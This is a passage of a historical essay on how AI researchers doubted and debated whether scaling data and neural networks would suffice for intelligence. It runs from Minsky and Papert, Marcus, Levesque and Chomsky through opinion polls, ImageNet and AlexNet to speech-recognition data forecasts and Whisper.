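Parity, the task of saying whether the number of black points in a picture is odd, is worse still. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, goes through the proof that at least one test must look at every point. If the machine has to keep a fixed margin between odd and even pictures, the largest weight for a picture of n points is at least 2 to the power n − 1, which is about half a million for 20 points and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100. Minsky and Papert pointed out that a machine may then need more memory for its weights than it would need to list all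 the figures, which makes it hard to say that it has abstracted anything from them.

A different kind of program can easily test for connectedness. Liu describes a small one from the book that moves around the picture step by step and has to remember only two locations, however large the picture is. The difficulty of a task therefore depends on the method as well as the amount of machinery. That is why Minsky and Papert objected to experimenting on small networks without considering what would happen when they were scaled up to a useful size.

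Minsky and Papert applied the same reasoning to learning. Rosenblatt's supporters could cite a theorem that a perceptron will eventually find weights that do the job, if such weights exist. Minsky and Papert replied that a machine could also find them by trying every possible setting in turn, so what matters is how long learning takes. For some tasks, the time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture. They concluded that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". They addressed the apparent counterexample of people, who learn almost anything, by arguing that people start with a highly structured brain, grow up in a highly structured culture, and still need years of childhood to become general learners.

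Neural networks returned to favour in the 1980s, when researchers found ways to train networks with additional layers between input and output, to which the 1969 theorems did not directly apply. Minsky and Papert reissued their book in 1988 with a new prologue and epilogue because, according to Liu, they felt that people had not learned its lesson and that history was repeating itself. *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) summarises the epilogue's warning that the new theories might rest on "quicksand", because they were based on toy-sized problems and no theoretical analysis showed that the networks would do as well at a realistic size. Papert expected networks to scale very badly, like programs that search through every possibility.

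Papert illustrated this with a network from *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the book that had done most to revive the field. The network took 2,232 training cycles to learn to tell whether two inputs, each either 0 or 1, were different (the parity problem for two points). One could be impressed that it learned this at all, since a single-layer network cannot, or struck by how slowly it learned. Papert wanted a theory of tasks that would explain why this one took so many cycles and predict which others would take longer.

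Papert also had a reason to expect trouble. The network has to learn to output yes for 1 and 0 and also for 0 and 1, and either task is much easier to learn alone than both are together. He and Minsky had proved that, for perceptrons, learning two tasks together can in some situations be harder than learning either one by an arbitrarily large factor. Supporters of the new networks assumed that this result did not apply to their networks. Papert thought they should assume it did until they could show otherwise.

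He rejected the explanation that neural networks had revived because computers had become powerful enough. He wrote that the influential demonstrations all ran on small computers and that researchers could easily have done them in 1970.

Papert had a broader objection to the search for one mechanism behind all intelligence, which he applied equally to people who wrote rules and people who trained networks. He argued that even if every mental process used the same basic mechanism, that would no more explain the mind than the origin of life explains why tigers have stripes. He thought there was more to learn from how playing chess differs from falling in love than from what they have in common. On this view, the scaling hypothesis offers an explanation at the wrong level, even if the learning algorithm works.

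Networks that worked at a realistic size would refute the forecast that they scale badly, but Papert's request for a theory and his complaint about the search for a universal mechanism would remain unanswered.

### Thoughts made of parts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the best-known philosophical argument against neural networks as a theory of the mind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They started from a fact they called systematicity, which is that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The same holds for understanding sentences. A tourist with a phrase book may know how to ask for the station and nothing else, but any native speaker of English who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".

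The traditional theory explains this easily. It holds that thoughts have parts and a grammar, as sentences do. The thoughts "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same symbols in different positions, so a mind that can form one has what it needs to form the other. On this theory, the mind also reasons by responding to how the symbols are arranged. It can infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold" by a rule that works for any two statements joined by "and".

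Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks do not explain why someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If one unit in a network stands for the whole thought that John loves Mary, nothing about networks in general requires another unit for the thought that Mary loves John. Using separate units for John, Mary and loving doesn't help, because the same three units would be on for both thoughts. To represent who loves whom, the network needs some way of combining the parts in a definite order.

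A supporter of networks could reply by building one that kept track of the order and had rules that depended on it. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such a network would only implement the traditional theory, much as a computer's circuits implement its programs. We might learn from it how the brain stores symbols, but thinking would still consist of operations on symbols.

This makes the argument hard to test by performance alone. A network trained on "John loves Mary" could be tested on "Mary loves John", and regular failure on such tests would support Fodor and Pylyshyn. But if the network succeeded, they could say that it had acquired symbols, or that it had happened to acquire the ability, while their question was why human minds always have it. They made a claim about what would explain human thought and did not forecast how well a large network would do on a test.

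The psychologist Gary Marcus made this line of thought easier to test. In *Multilayer Perceptrons*, Marcus (2003) argues that networks with layers of units between input and output are not an adequate basis for cognition, though he treats them as the only clearly formulated rival to the theory that the mind manipulates symbols. In an experiment he published in 1998, he trained such a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. A person who sees 1010 copied as 1010 and 0100 copied as 0100 will copy 1111 as 1111. The network correctly copied even numbers it had not seen, but given 1111 it typically produced 1110.

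The network made this mistake because its training algorithm changes the weight of a connection in proportion to the signal that passes through it. The last digit of every training example was 0, so no signal ever passed through the connections from that input, and their weights never changed. The network also learned to keep the last output at 0. Training on more even numbers would not have helped. The network had learned each position separately, whereas a person seems to learn a rule with a variable in it, "whatever x is, answer x", and applies it to any digit in any position.

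In November 2012, when newspapers were starting to cover deep learning, Marcus listed its weaknesses in a *New Yorker* article, *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (Marcus, 2012). He called it only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines. He wrote that such methods had no way of representing causes, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms. A program that has learned that flu and fever go together can use either one to predict the other, but it may not capture the fact that bringing down the fever doesn't cure the flu. He wrote that these methods were also likely to have trouble with abstract ideas such as "sibling" and "identical to". These relations can hold between people or things of any appearance, so a program cannot learn them from appearance alone.

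Marcus added that deep learning had no obvious way of making logical inferences and was a long way from using general knowledge of what objects are, what they are for and how people typically use them. He did not tell researchers to give it up, but he thought the most powerful AI systems of the time combined methods like it with others. One example was Watson, the IBM program that had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which also used statistical inference and deduction. His doubts were specific enough to test by asking a program about causes, siblings or the uses of a hammer.

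Marcus restated the case more fully a few years later in an interview, *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* (Marcus, 2016). He started from the premise that a language has infinitely many sentences and any collection of data is finite. Like Halevy and colleagues, he pointed out that expert labelling is expensive, and he said that nobody had a large collection of sentences labelled with their meanings. Learning programs also depend on new cases being similar to the training cases, which nobody can guarantee. For example, a Google captioning program correctly described a dog catching a Frisbee but labelled a street sign with stickers on it as a refrigerator with food in it.

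Marcus's other example was a self-driving car that comes across a parade. A human driver who has seldom seen one can still work out that the road is full of people and that it would be best to wait. A car that only memorises can handle a parade only if its training data included parades. Marcus accepted that "brute force" had worked well for speech recognition, and expected it to keep working wherever data was easy to get and an occasional mistake did not matter. But he did not think there was enough data in the world to reach scientific understanding that way, and he noted that children need far less data.

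### The ball and the table

Many of the doubters were leading figures in AI. In 2013, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gave its award for research excellence to Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto. Earlier winners included McCarthy, Minsky and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Levesque argued in his award lecture, *On Our Best Behaviour*, that AI researchers had become too interested in programs that seem intelligent and had neglected what intelligent behaviour depends on.

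Levesque asked his audience to consider the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of steel". English speakers know at once that "it" is the ball, and that "it" would be the table if "steel" were replaced with "styrofoam". Pairs of sentences like this, in which changing a word changes what a pronoun refers to, are called Winograd schemas. A program with enough text might get both right without knowing anything about balls or tables. It might only have found that "steel" often occurs near words like "crashed", and "styrofoam" near words like "broke".

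He then replaced the material with one he had invented, so that the ball crashed through the table because "it" was made of XYZZY. No text contains statistics about XYZZY, so a listener can only guess whether "it" means the ball or the table. The listener then learns that XYZZY is trademarked, usually white, and almost entirely air. The first two facts don't help, but anyone can tell from the third that the table was made of XYZZY, since a ball made of it could not have crashed through the table.

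The invented word removes the shortcut. A person who answers correctly combines a fact learned a moment ago with common knowledge about weight and strength, and draws a conclusion about an event nobody has described before. Levesque thought that people reason this way all the time, and that a larger store of text could not replace this reasoning because the fact needed to settle the question is given only with the question. He wanted researchers to return to programs that store knowledge explicitly and reason from it.

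Levesque objected to treating text as one undifferentiated mass of data, though not to learning from it. He suggested that a program should use a little knowledge to understand simple language, use that to gain more knowledge, and then go on to harder language. He also saw the enthusiasm for big data as part of a habit he called "serial silver bulletism". AI researchers had successively placed their hopes in automated theorem proving, in expert systems (programs that apply rules supplied by human experts) and in robots that react directly to their surroundings, and each time they had looked back on the previous hope as naive.

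The XYZZY question tests the prediction that a program trained only to exploit patterns in text will do no better than chance when the answer depends on a fact it has just been given. The test does not depend on keeping the questions secret, because anyone can invent new materials and accidents.

### Entering knowledge by hand

If programs lack common knowledge and cannot get it from statistics, people might have to give it to them. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum made the fullest case for this in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, and Lenat had started a project called Cyc in 1984 to write down common sense in a form a computer could reason with.

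In "On the Thresholds of Knowledge", Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that a program performs well mainly because it knows a great deal about its subject, and that general methods of reasoning contribute much less. An expert system with a few hundred rules about infections can diagnose them well, but it has nothing to fall back on when something unexpected happens. Given a rusty car, it might diagnose an infection. People in an unfamiliar situation use more general knowledge or draw an analogy with something quite different. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a program needs very broad knowledge, as well as expertise, to cope with the unexpected.

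It would be much easier to have a program learn everyday knowledge for itself than to enter it by hand, and Lenat had tried. His programs AM and Eurisko made interesting discoveries for a while but then stopped. He and Feigenbaum concluded that a new fact has to connect with old ones, so a learner who knows very little can learn only very slowly. Ordinary text makes this worse because writers leave out whatever they expect every reader to know. For example, a journalist reporting a death would not add that the person will be absent from work the following week.

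Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore proposed that people enter the first large body of knowledge by hand. Once the program had enough knowledge to understand text, it could add more by reading faster than people could by typing, and eventually it would make its own discoveries. They hoped to switch from typing to reading in the 1990s. Halevy and colleagues later thought that coding knowledge by hand was hopelessly expensive, but Lenat and Feigenbaum's plan required that expense only once.

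This was also a kind of argument for scale, since they thought earlier programs had failed because they contained too little knowledge. They disagreed with advocates of machine learning over how a program could acquire enough of it. Their view implies that a program that starts with no knowledge will not learn common sense from any amount of ordinary text, because it has too little to connect the text to.

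Cyc was still going more than thirty years after it began, but Marcus said it had never had a huge impact. He thought Lenat had kept it too secret and too separate from the rest of the field, and had perhaps started too early, when researchers knew little about representing uncertain knowledge. He still wanted AI to return to the spirit of the project. He compared deep learning to trying to understand the world from its shadows, which can show that objects exist and move but leave out a great deal. A household robot, he said, would need to know exactly what is on the table and what it might knock over.

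### Prediction and explanation

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected to learning from data for a reason that did not depend on how well it worked. At a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2011, he said that statistical models of language had produced some successes and many failures. He also questioned researchers' standard of success, which was whether a model came close to reproducing a mass of raw data. He thought this standard was new in the history of science.

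For Chomsky, the science of language has to explain why human languages have the structures they do and how children acquire them. In his view, a model that predicts the next word explains neither, however accurate it is, because it would predict the words of an impossible language just as readily if trained on one. Physicists, by comparison, discovered the laws of motion by rolling balls down smooth slopes, ignoring the friction, and looking for principles that would explain what they saw. A statistical model of a million hours of film of everyday events might well predict the next few seconds better than a physicist could, without containing any such principles.

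Norvig, who had written *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* with Halevy and Pereira, replied later that year in an essay, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. The title refers to the statistician Leo Breiman's distinction between people who try to model how nature produces its data and people who only want an algorithm that predicts well. Norvig accepted that engineering success is not the goal of science, but he thought it was evidence that a theory had got something right. Search engines, speech recognition and translation all relied on trained statistical models by then, and Chomsky's approach had produced nothing comparable. Norvig also defended collecting facts, which takes up most of the published literature in any science. He admitted that a model with billions of parameters is hard to understand, but said that researchers could still learn from it by studying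 where it succeeds and fails.

One of Chomsky's objections could be tested. In 1957 he argued that statistics cannot tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one. Nobody had ever said "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" or the same words in reverse order, so a statistical model would have to assign both the same low probability, though any English speaker can tell that only the first is grammatical. This is true of a model that only counts whole sentences or word sequences. But Norvig reported that Pereira had trained a somewhat better model on newspaper text, one that grouped words into classes it had learned, and that it assigned the grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of the reversed one.

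Evidence of this kind could not settle the wider disagreement, because the two men had different views of what a language is. Chomsky looked for a small set of principles underlying the untidy facts of speech. Norvig thought that languages are the messy result of evolution and history, so a theory of them would have to contain many probabilities. If Norvig is right, a very large statistical model may be roughly what an explanation of language looks like, and not just a very good record of the facts to be explained, as Chomsky's view implies.

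Levesque's lecture raised a similar doubt about intelligence. He asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Most people have never thought about this, but they can picture the short legs and the high fences and answer no. A program could also answer no by using a trick. It could search for any mention of crocodiles in steeplechases, find none, and assume that it can't happen. The answer would be right, but the program would give the same answer about gazelles, which presumably could clear the fences.

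The question about gazelles exposes that particular trick, and a tester can keep asking such questions as long as the program makes mistakes. But Levesque's concern was scientific and would remain after the mistakes stopped, because a researcher cannot tell from correct answers alone what they depend on. He disagreed both with those who said that intelligence is only a collection of tricks and with the philosophers who said that behaviour can never show intelligence. He thought AI should study how intelligent behaviour comes about, so a high score would give researchers something to investigate but would not by itself show whether the program understood the questions.

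## How common the doubt was and what began to change it

Most AI researchers before 2014 probably doubted that scale would be enough for human-level intelligence, but no poll from those years seems to have asked them. Levesque, Marcus and Chomsky were prominent critics, which does not show that their doubts were typical. Far fewer researchers seem to have doubted that more data and faster computers would help, and in some branches of the field hardly anyone did. The evidence is a few polls on related questions and a larger number of recollections, mostly from people who turned out to be right.

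### Polls from the time

The best poll of the period is the one that Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they asked researchers about a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The opening question was which research approaches might contribute the most to developing it. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked. These are the results for nine of them:

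| Approach | Share of respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine memory, reasoning and other faculties in one system) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms discovered by studying how the brain computes | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods currently completely unknown | 32.5% |
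| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

The field does not look hostile to scale in these results, since neural networks, hardware and data each got far more votes than logic. But a vote meant only that an approach might be among the main contributors, and the percentages for all 17 options add up to about 474, so the average respondent chose nearly five. A believer in the scaling hypothesis would presumably have chosen neural networks, hardware and datasets together. Müller and Bostrom do not report how many people did, but it can't have been more than the 35.5 per cent who chose datasets, and it may have been far fewer. Even those people may have thought something else was needed as well, and about a third of all respondents chose methods that nobody had yet discovered.

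The sample was also odd. Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. The largest group, with 72 replies, had attended conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth, which most of the field was not pursuing directly. Another 43 had attended a Thessaloniki conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many participants were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. Only 29 replies came from the 100 most cited authors in AI, and 26 from the roughly 250 members of the Greek AI association. The groups gave similar answers about research approaches, except on copying a whole brain in software, which 46 per cent of the AGI group chose and none of the most cited authors did. The mix of groups may therefore have distorted the answers to this question less than one would expect.

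People who thought the whole subject was confused may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI who had spoken at Thessaloniki, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 of the people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the majority who had not replied were more pessimistic about dates, but three answers are too few to establish much.

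Some respondents seem to have taken the question about approaches lightly. About 30 ticked the option saying that no method would ever contribute to such a machine, yet only seven said that it would never have an even chance of existing. The others must have either skipped the question about dates or given a date for a machine they had just said no method would help build. Müller and Bostrom had included the list partly to get people thinking before asking them for dates, and they gave little weight to the particular options.

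An older poll, which Müller and Bostrom obtained from its organisers, gives a rough minimum for how many people doubted that scale would be enough. In 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years of AI research. Its audience included many prominent researchers, as well as graduate students and a few theorists. The organisers asked them when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "never" and another 50 chose more than fifty years. Anyone who answered "never" must also have doubted that scale would be enough. However, "every other aspect" is a demanding standard, and some of those people might have accepted that a machine could do most human jobs.

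### What the believers remember

The recollections describe much stronger opposition than the polls do. Fei-Fei Li started building ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, at Princeton University in 2007. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a mentor told her a few months into the project that she had taken the idea "way too far". When she presented it at the main computer vision conference in 2009, the organisers gave her a poster space instead of a lecture. She later said that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data".

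Ilya Sutskever similarly recalls, in a passage Branwen quotes in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that people in machine learning didn't think neural networks could do much or that anyone could train large ones. By his account, the ideas already existed, but the field lacked labelled data and compute, and then the conviction that combining them would work. Branwen goes further and writes that in 2010 everyone in the world who genuinely believed in deep learning would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room.

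Li and Sutskever made their names by betting against what they describe as the general opinion, and their story is better if everyone else disagreed with them. Li's remark cannot be literally true. In the year she started, Hays and Efros were filling holes in photographs using two million others, and Google was training language models on trillions of words. Her own earlier collection, Caltech 101, had only 9,000 pictures, but so many researchers used it that it became a standard test. Her colleagues specifically doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from a collection as big as ImageNet.

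Branwen's claim that the believers would have fit in a conference room is hard to check, since he doesn't say what counts as genuine belief. Two years later, about 67 of Müller and Bostrom's survey respondents selected neural networks. That many people could fit in a conference room, but they were two-fifths of a sample that wasn't chosen for its interest in neural networks.

Three people give accounts of their earlier views that do them no credit. That is a small number, but their accounts are more convincing because they gain nothing by the admission. Branwen, who had once dismissed forecasts like Moravec's as numerology, writes, "I was wrong and they were right". The writer of the Understanding AI article took a computer science course at Princeton in 2008 and came away thinking that neural networks had become a backwater, unaware that Li's team was working in the same building. In a comment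 below the article, a reader who had spent more than thirty years on symbolic AI, which uses explicit symbols and rules, recalls never thinking that neural networks could do more than recognise characters.

Researchers can also be wrong about what their colleagues think, even at the time. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP) in May and June of that year, asking for their own opinions and their guesses about everyone else's. A large majority rejected the idea that the methods of the day, given enough data and compute, would be able to solve nearly every problem that matters in NLP, but respondents thought the idea was much more popular than it was. They overestimated support for scaling, while Li and Sutskever may have underestimated it, so an impression of what "people" believed is weak evidence in either direction.

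### Fields that already wanted more data

Well before 2014, "there's no data like more data" was a common saying among researchers in speech recognition and machine translation. They already used statistical systems and could see error fall as they added recordings or text. Even Roger Moore, whose 2003 calculation was discouraging, assumed that speech recognisers would keep improving with more speech.

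In computer vision the question was more open, and Zhu and colleagues still thought it worth testing in 2012. Even they blamed the detectors of the time and did not claim that data was useless.

The usual doubt was therefore whether scale would be enough. A researcher could spend a career collecting speech and still think that a machine would need something quite different to reason. There was also a narrower doubt about neural networks, which had read handwriting well in the 1990s but had done badly on larger, more complex images. By 2008 many researchers preferred support vector machines, a mathematically tidier way of separating examples into categories. The 2012 ImageNet contest did much to remove the doubt about neural networks but had much less bearing on whether scale would be enough.

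### The ImageNet contest of 2012

Li wanted a collection that covered nearly every kind of object people commonly encounter. The final version had 14 million pictures in almost 22,000 categories. She first planned to have students choose and label the pictures, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Using Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks cut the time to two years, with three people checking each picture.

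To attract attention to ImageNet, Li turned a smaller version of it, with 1.4 million pictures in 1,000 categories, into an annual contest. The results of the first two years favoured the sceptics, because established methods gained very little from having far more labelled pictures. The support vector machine that won in 2010 was only slightly better than existing work, and the one that won in 2011 was hardly better than the first. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too much for most algorithms.

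In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered the contest with a neural network later named AlexNet. Each program was allowed five guesses per picture. AlexNet's guesses missed the right answer for about 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with about 25 per cent for the 2011 winner. The error rate had barely changed the year before.

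AlexNet was a convolutional network, the type that Yann LeCun had developed some twenty years earlier to read handwritten digits. According to Understanding AI, its architecture differed little from LeCun's, and the main change was size. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor.

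This result fit poorly with the forecast by Zhu and colleagues that the largest gains would come from better representations and learning algorithms. AlexNet did learn better representations than the hand-designed features they had tested, but it did so with a largely old design at a thousand times the old size. The contests of 2010 and 2011, however, support their finding that a large dataset does little for a model that can't make use of it, so Li's critics had been right about the algorithms they knew.

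Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also wrote in their paper that faster processors and bigger datasets would improve their results. That prediction is better evidence of what they believed than any later interview, because they published it before anyone could know whether it was true. It was a modest forecast about the error rate of one kind of network on one kind of task.

Opinion in computer vision changed quickly. When Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence that October, LeCun stood up and called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Within months Google paid $44 million for a company that consisted of Hinton and his two students. Müller and Bostrom sent out their first questionnaires in November, so some of the support they found for neural networks may have been only a few weeks old. But Marcus published his list of the weaknesses of deep learning that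 November too, and AlexNet's better score at naming objects in photographs gave him no reason to withdraw it, because the task included no questions about causes or siblings.

### Translation with large networks

Two years later, in December 2014, Sutskever made a much broader claim in a conference talk on translation, based on a paper by Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*. Deep networks, they wrote, worked well wherever there were large labelled training sets, but could not turn one sequence into another, because the usual kind needed inputs and outputs of a fixed size and sentences vary in length. They used one network to convert the English sentence, word by word, into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second to produce the French from that list. This system learned the whole task from pairs of translated sentences, whereas Google's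 earlier system had used separate models for the two halves of the problem.

Sutskever told his audience that a big enough network with enough data was bound to succeed. In an interview with Beyer, *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, he said that anyone who trained a very large and deep network on a lot of data would "almost necessarily succeed". He dated the belief to his doctoral work on training methods, when most researchers preferred to train deep networks one layer at a time. In a 2015 interview that Interconnects quotes in *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, he reasoned that a deep network is such a rich model that it is hard to imagine what it can't do, so with a large dataset a simple learning algorithm will find a good set of connections.

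These statements from the right period are close to the scaling hypothesis. They are also hard to disprove, since a believer can always blame a failure on too small a network or too little data. And Sutskever was talking about supervised learning, in which every example comes with the correct answer. A programmer with millions of translated sentences could expect to train a good translation program, but nobody had millions of correct answers for how to run a company or do original science. Sutskever did not say in these interviews that a large network would learn to do either.

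The translation network also shows how hard it is to separate scale from invention. Enlarging an ordinary network would not have let it handle sentences of arbitrary length. Sutskever and his colleagues had to arrange the networks in a new way before greater size and more data could help. Slides credited to Sutskever, which Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) used in *CSC411/2515*, a machine learning course in Toronto, include the title "Success is the only possible outcome". Two slides later, they describe the question of why deep networks generalise as still partly open.

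### Opinion since then

Researchers have since accepted large neural networks almost everywhere, but in polls most still reject the sufficiency claim. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report it published in March 2025. Of those surveyed, 76 per cent rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Despite the headline, the question covered current approaches in general, not only language models.

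AAAI (2025) reports that 67 per cent of the 475 participants were academics and 19 per cent worked in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Participants chose which topics to answer questions on (a little over half chose reasoning, and 31 per cent chose robots and other embodied AI), so the 76 per cent is presumably a share of those who chose AGI. Among those who chose reasoning, 62 per cent thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned as well as a person, a view similar to Fodor's and Levesque's.

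LeCun holds both positions. He hailed AlexNet as proof in 2012, and Fortune (2025) quotes him, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that just scaling up large language models would not lead to human-level AI.

No later poll seems to have repeated the AAAI question. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That suggests they take its progress seriously, but researchers can fear what AI companies will build without believing that scaling alone will produce it. Expert reviews remain divided or doubtful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still sorts experts into opposing camps on whether scaling will be enough, and Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reports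 that Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI finds that scaling is reaching its limits.

The AAAI result is also evidence of how common the doubt was before 2014. Its respondents had seen GPT-3 and several generations of stronger models, and about three-quarters of those who answered still thought that scaling would not be enough. The proportion is unlikely to have been lower in 2012, when the best-known success of a large neural network was naming the objects in photographs. The comparison is loose, because the two polls reached different people and "current approaches" meant something else by 2025.

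## Whether error keeps falling as data and models grow

Forecasts are a good test of the predictability claim, which says that error falls in a regular way as scale grows. Roger Moore made one of the first long-range forecasts, a discouraging one for speech recognition, in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2003).

### Moore's forecast for speech

Researchers score a speech recogniser by its word error rate, the number of words it gets wrong, misses or adds as a percentage of the words spoken. Moore took his figures from Lori Lamel and colleagues, who had trained a recogniser on different amounts of broadcast news. In one version of their experiment, the error rate was 25.7 per cent after 6 hours of speech and 19.9 per cent after 108 hours. The results lay close to a straight line when Moore plotted them against the logarithm of the number of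 hours.

Error fell by 5.8 percentage points as the data grew 18-fold, from 6 to 108 hours of speech. That is about 4.6 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, eliminating the remaining 19.9 points would take another 4.3 tenfold increases, or about 2.2 million hours of speech. Moore extended the lines through all the results, including those of a second version of the experiment, and estimated that eliminating error would take 3 to 10 million hours. His estimate from a later set of experiments by the same group was 600,000 to 800,000 hours.

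Moore then estimated that a ten-year-old, who already understands speech well, has heard about 10,000 hours of it, and an 80-year-old about 150,000. The machine would therefore need between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of speech. He concluded that the field needed "a change in approach" that would make error fall faster with each added hour.

A straight line can't be the right curve for ever, since it eventually predicts an error rate below zero. A power law through the same two points has an exponent of −0.088 and never reaches zero. Between 6 and 108 hours the two curves are never more than 0.2 points apart, so nobody could have chosen between them from these results. They give very different forecasts further out:

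| Hours of training speech | Error on the straight line | Error on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 680,000 | 2.4% | 9.2% |
| 5 million | below zero | 7.7% |

The power law makes Moore's case much stronger. In a comparison he cited, speech recognisers made about ten times as many errors as people. Under the power law, cutting error to a tenth would take about 200 billion times as much speech data.

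The later experiments already gave some reason to doubt the straight line. With hand-made transcripts, error fell from 53.1 per cent after 0.2 hours to 33.3 per cent after one hour, a rate of 28 points per tenfold increase in data. Between 33 and 123 hours, the rate was less than 5 points. The curve was clearly flattening, although Moore called the relationship nearly linear. His estimate of 800,000 hours matches a line through only the last part of the curve.

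### What millions of hours achieved

OpenAI later trained a recogniser, Whisper, on about as much speech as Moore's lower estimates. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team collected 680,000 hours of already transcribed audio from the internet. Of these, 117,000 hours were in languages other than English and 125,000 were translations into English. The transcripts varied in quality, so the team filtered out the worst, including many that other speech recognisers had produced. They used an existing neural network architecture, the transformer, which is also behind GPT-3, so that improvements in the model would not be confused with the effect of the data.

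Whisper's error kept falling as it was trained on more speech, but the gains in English became small. Average error on the English tests fell from 30.5 per cent with about 3,400 hours of training data to 10.9 per cent with 54,000. Training on the full collection, which was 12.5 times larger, lowered it by only one more percentage point. In other languages, for which there was much less speech, the same increase cut error from 36.4 to 29.2 per cent. English error may have been close to the lowest achievable, or the model may have been too small to benefit from so much speech.

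The choice of test also affects the answer. In 2015 Amodei and colleagues, then at Baidu, reported a speech recogniser with an error rate of 5.3 per cent on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings, compared with 5.8 per cent for people. They suspected that clear read speech left little room for further improvement, but by 2021 the best system's error on that test had fallen to 1.4 per cent. However, Radford and colleagues found that recognisers trained on LibriSpeech made roughly twice as many errors as a person on recordings from elsewhere. Their own recogniser, Whisper, whose training data included none of the test collections, came much closer to human performance across them.

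*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared speech recognisers with native speakers of British English. It tested both on the same sentences, some recorded through a face mask, in artificial noise or pub noise. The large version of Whisper did better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where the two were about equal. The smaller systems did worse than the listeners. OpenAI had trained the large version on about 5 million hours of speech, most of which an earlier version of Whisper had transcribed.

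According to the University of Zurich's account of the study, people who missed part of a sentence tended to write down a fragment, while the large Whisper model often completed the sentence incorrectly. The results cover only English, and the university notes that recognition remains difficult in almost all other languages.

Moore's estimate has held up better than his advice. Whisper's 5 million hours of training speech fall within his range of 3 to 10 million, though this is partly luck, because Whisper is a different kind of system and its error is still far from zero. He was wrong to think that so much speech was unobtainable, since the web supplied it. But the field also changed its approach, as he had asked, when neural networks replaced the statistical recognisers of his day. His comparison with people still holds, because 5 million hours is more than 30 lifetimes of listening.

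### The same pattern in other fields

In 2017 Chen Sun and colleagues at Google returned to the question that Zhu and colleagues had asked about object detectors in 2012. Sun's team had 300 million pictures, about 300 times as many as researchers normally used from ImageNet. Software had labelled the pictures, and roughly a fifth of the labels were wrong. The team trained convolutional networks on samples of 10 million pictures or more, then tested how well the networks could learn to find objects in photographs.

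Sun's team found that performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pictures, with no sign of levelling off at 300 million. Larger networks gained more from the extra pictures than smaller ones. This makes the 2012 result much less persuasive. It also supports the view of Zhu and colleagues that the structure of the detectors was to blame, since the team's networks learned their own features.

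In the same year, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu went further in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, measuring learning curves for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Error followed a power law in all four, except with very small training sets, where a network has seen too little to do much better than guessing. They expected the power law to break down with very large training sets too, as error approached a floor set by mistakes and ambiguities in the data.

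Theories of learning had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, steeper than the measured ones that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite. For speech the exponent was about −0.3, so ten times the data halved the error. On the power law through Moore's figures, ten times the data cuts error by only 18 per cent. The tests were different, but the comparison suggests that neural networks did change the slope, as Moore had hoped.

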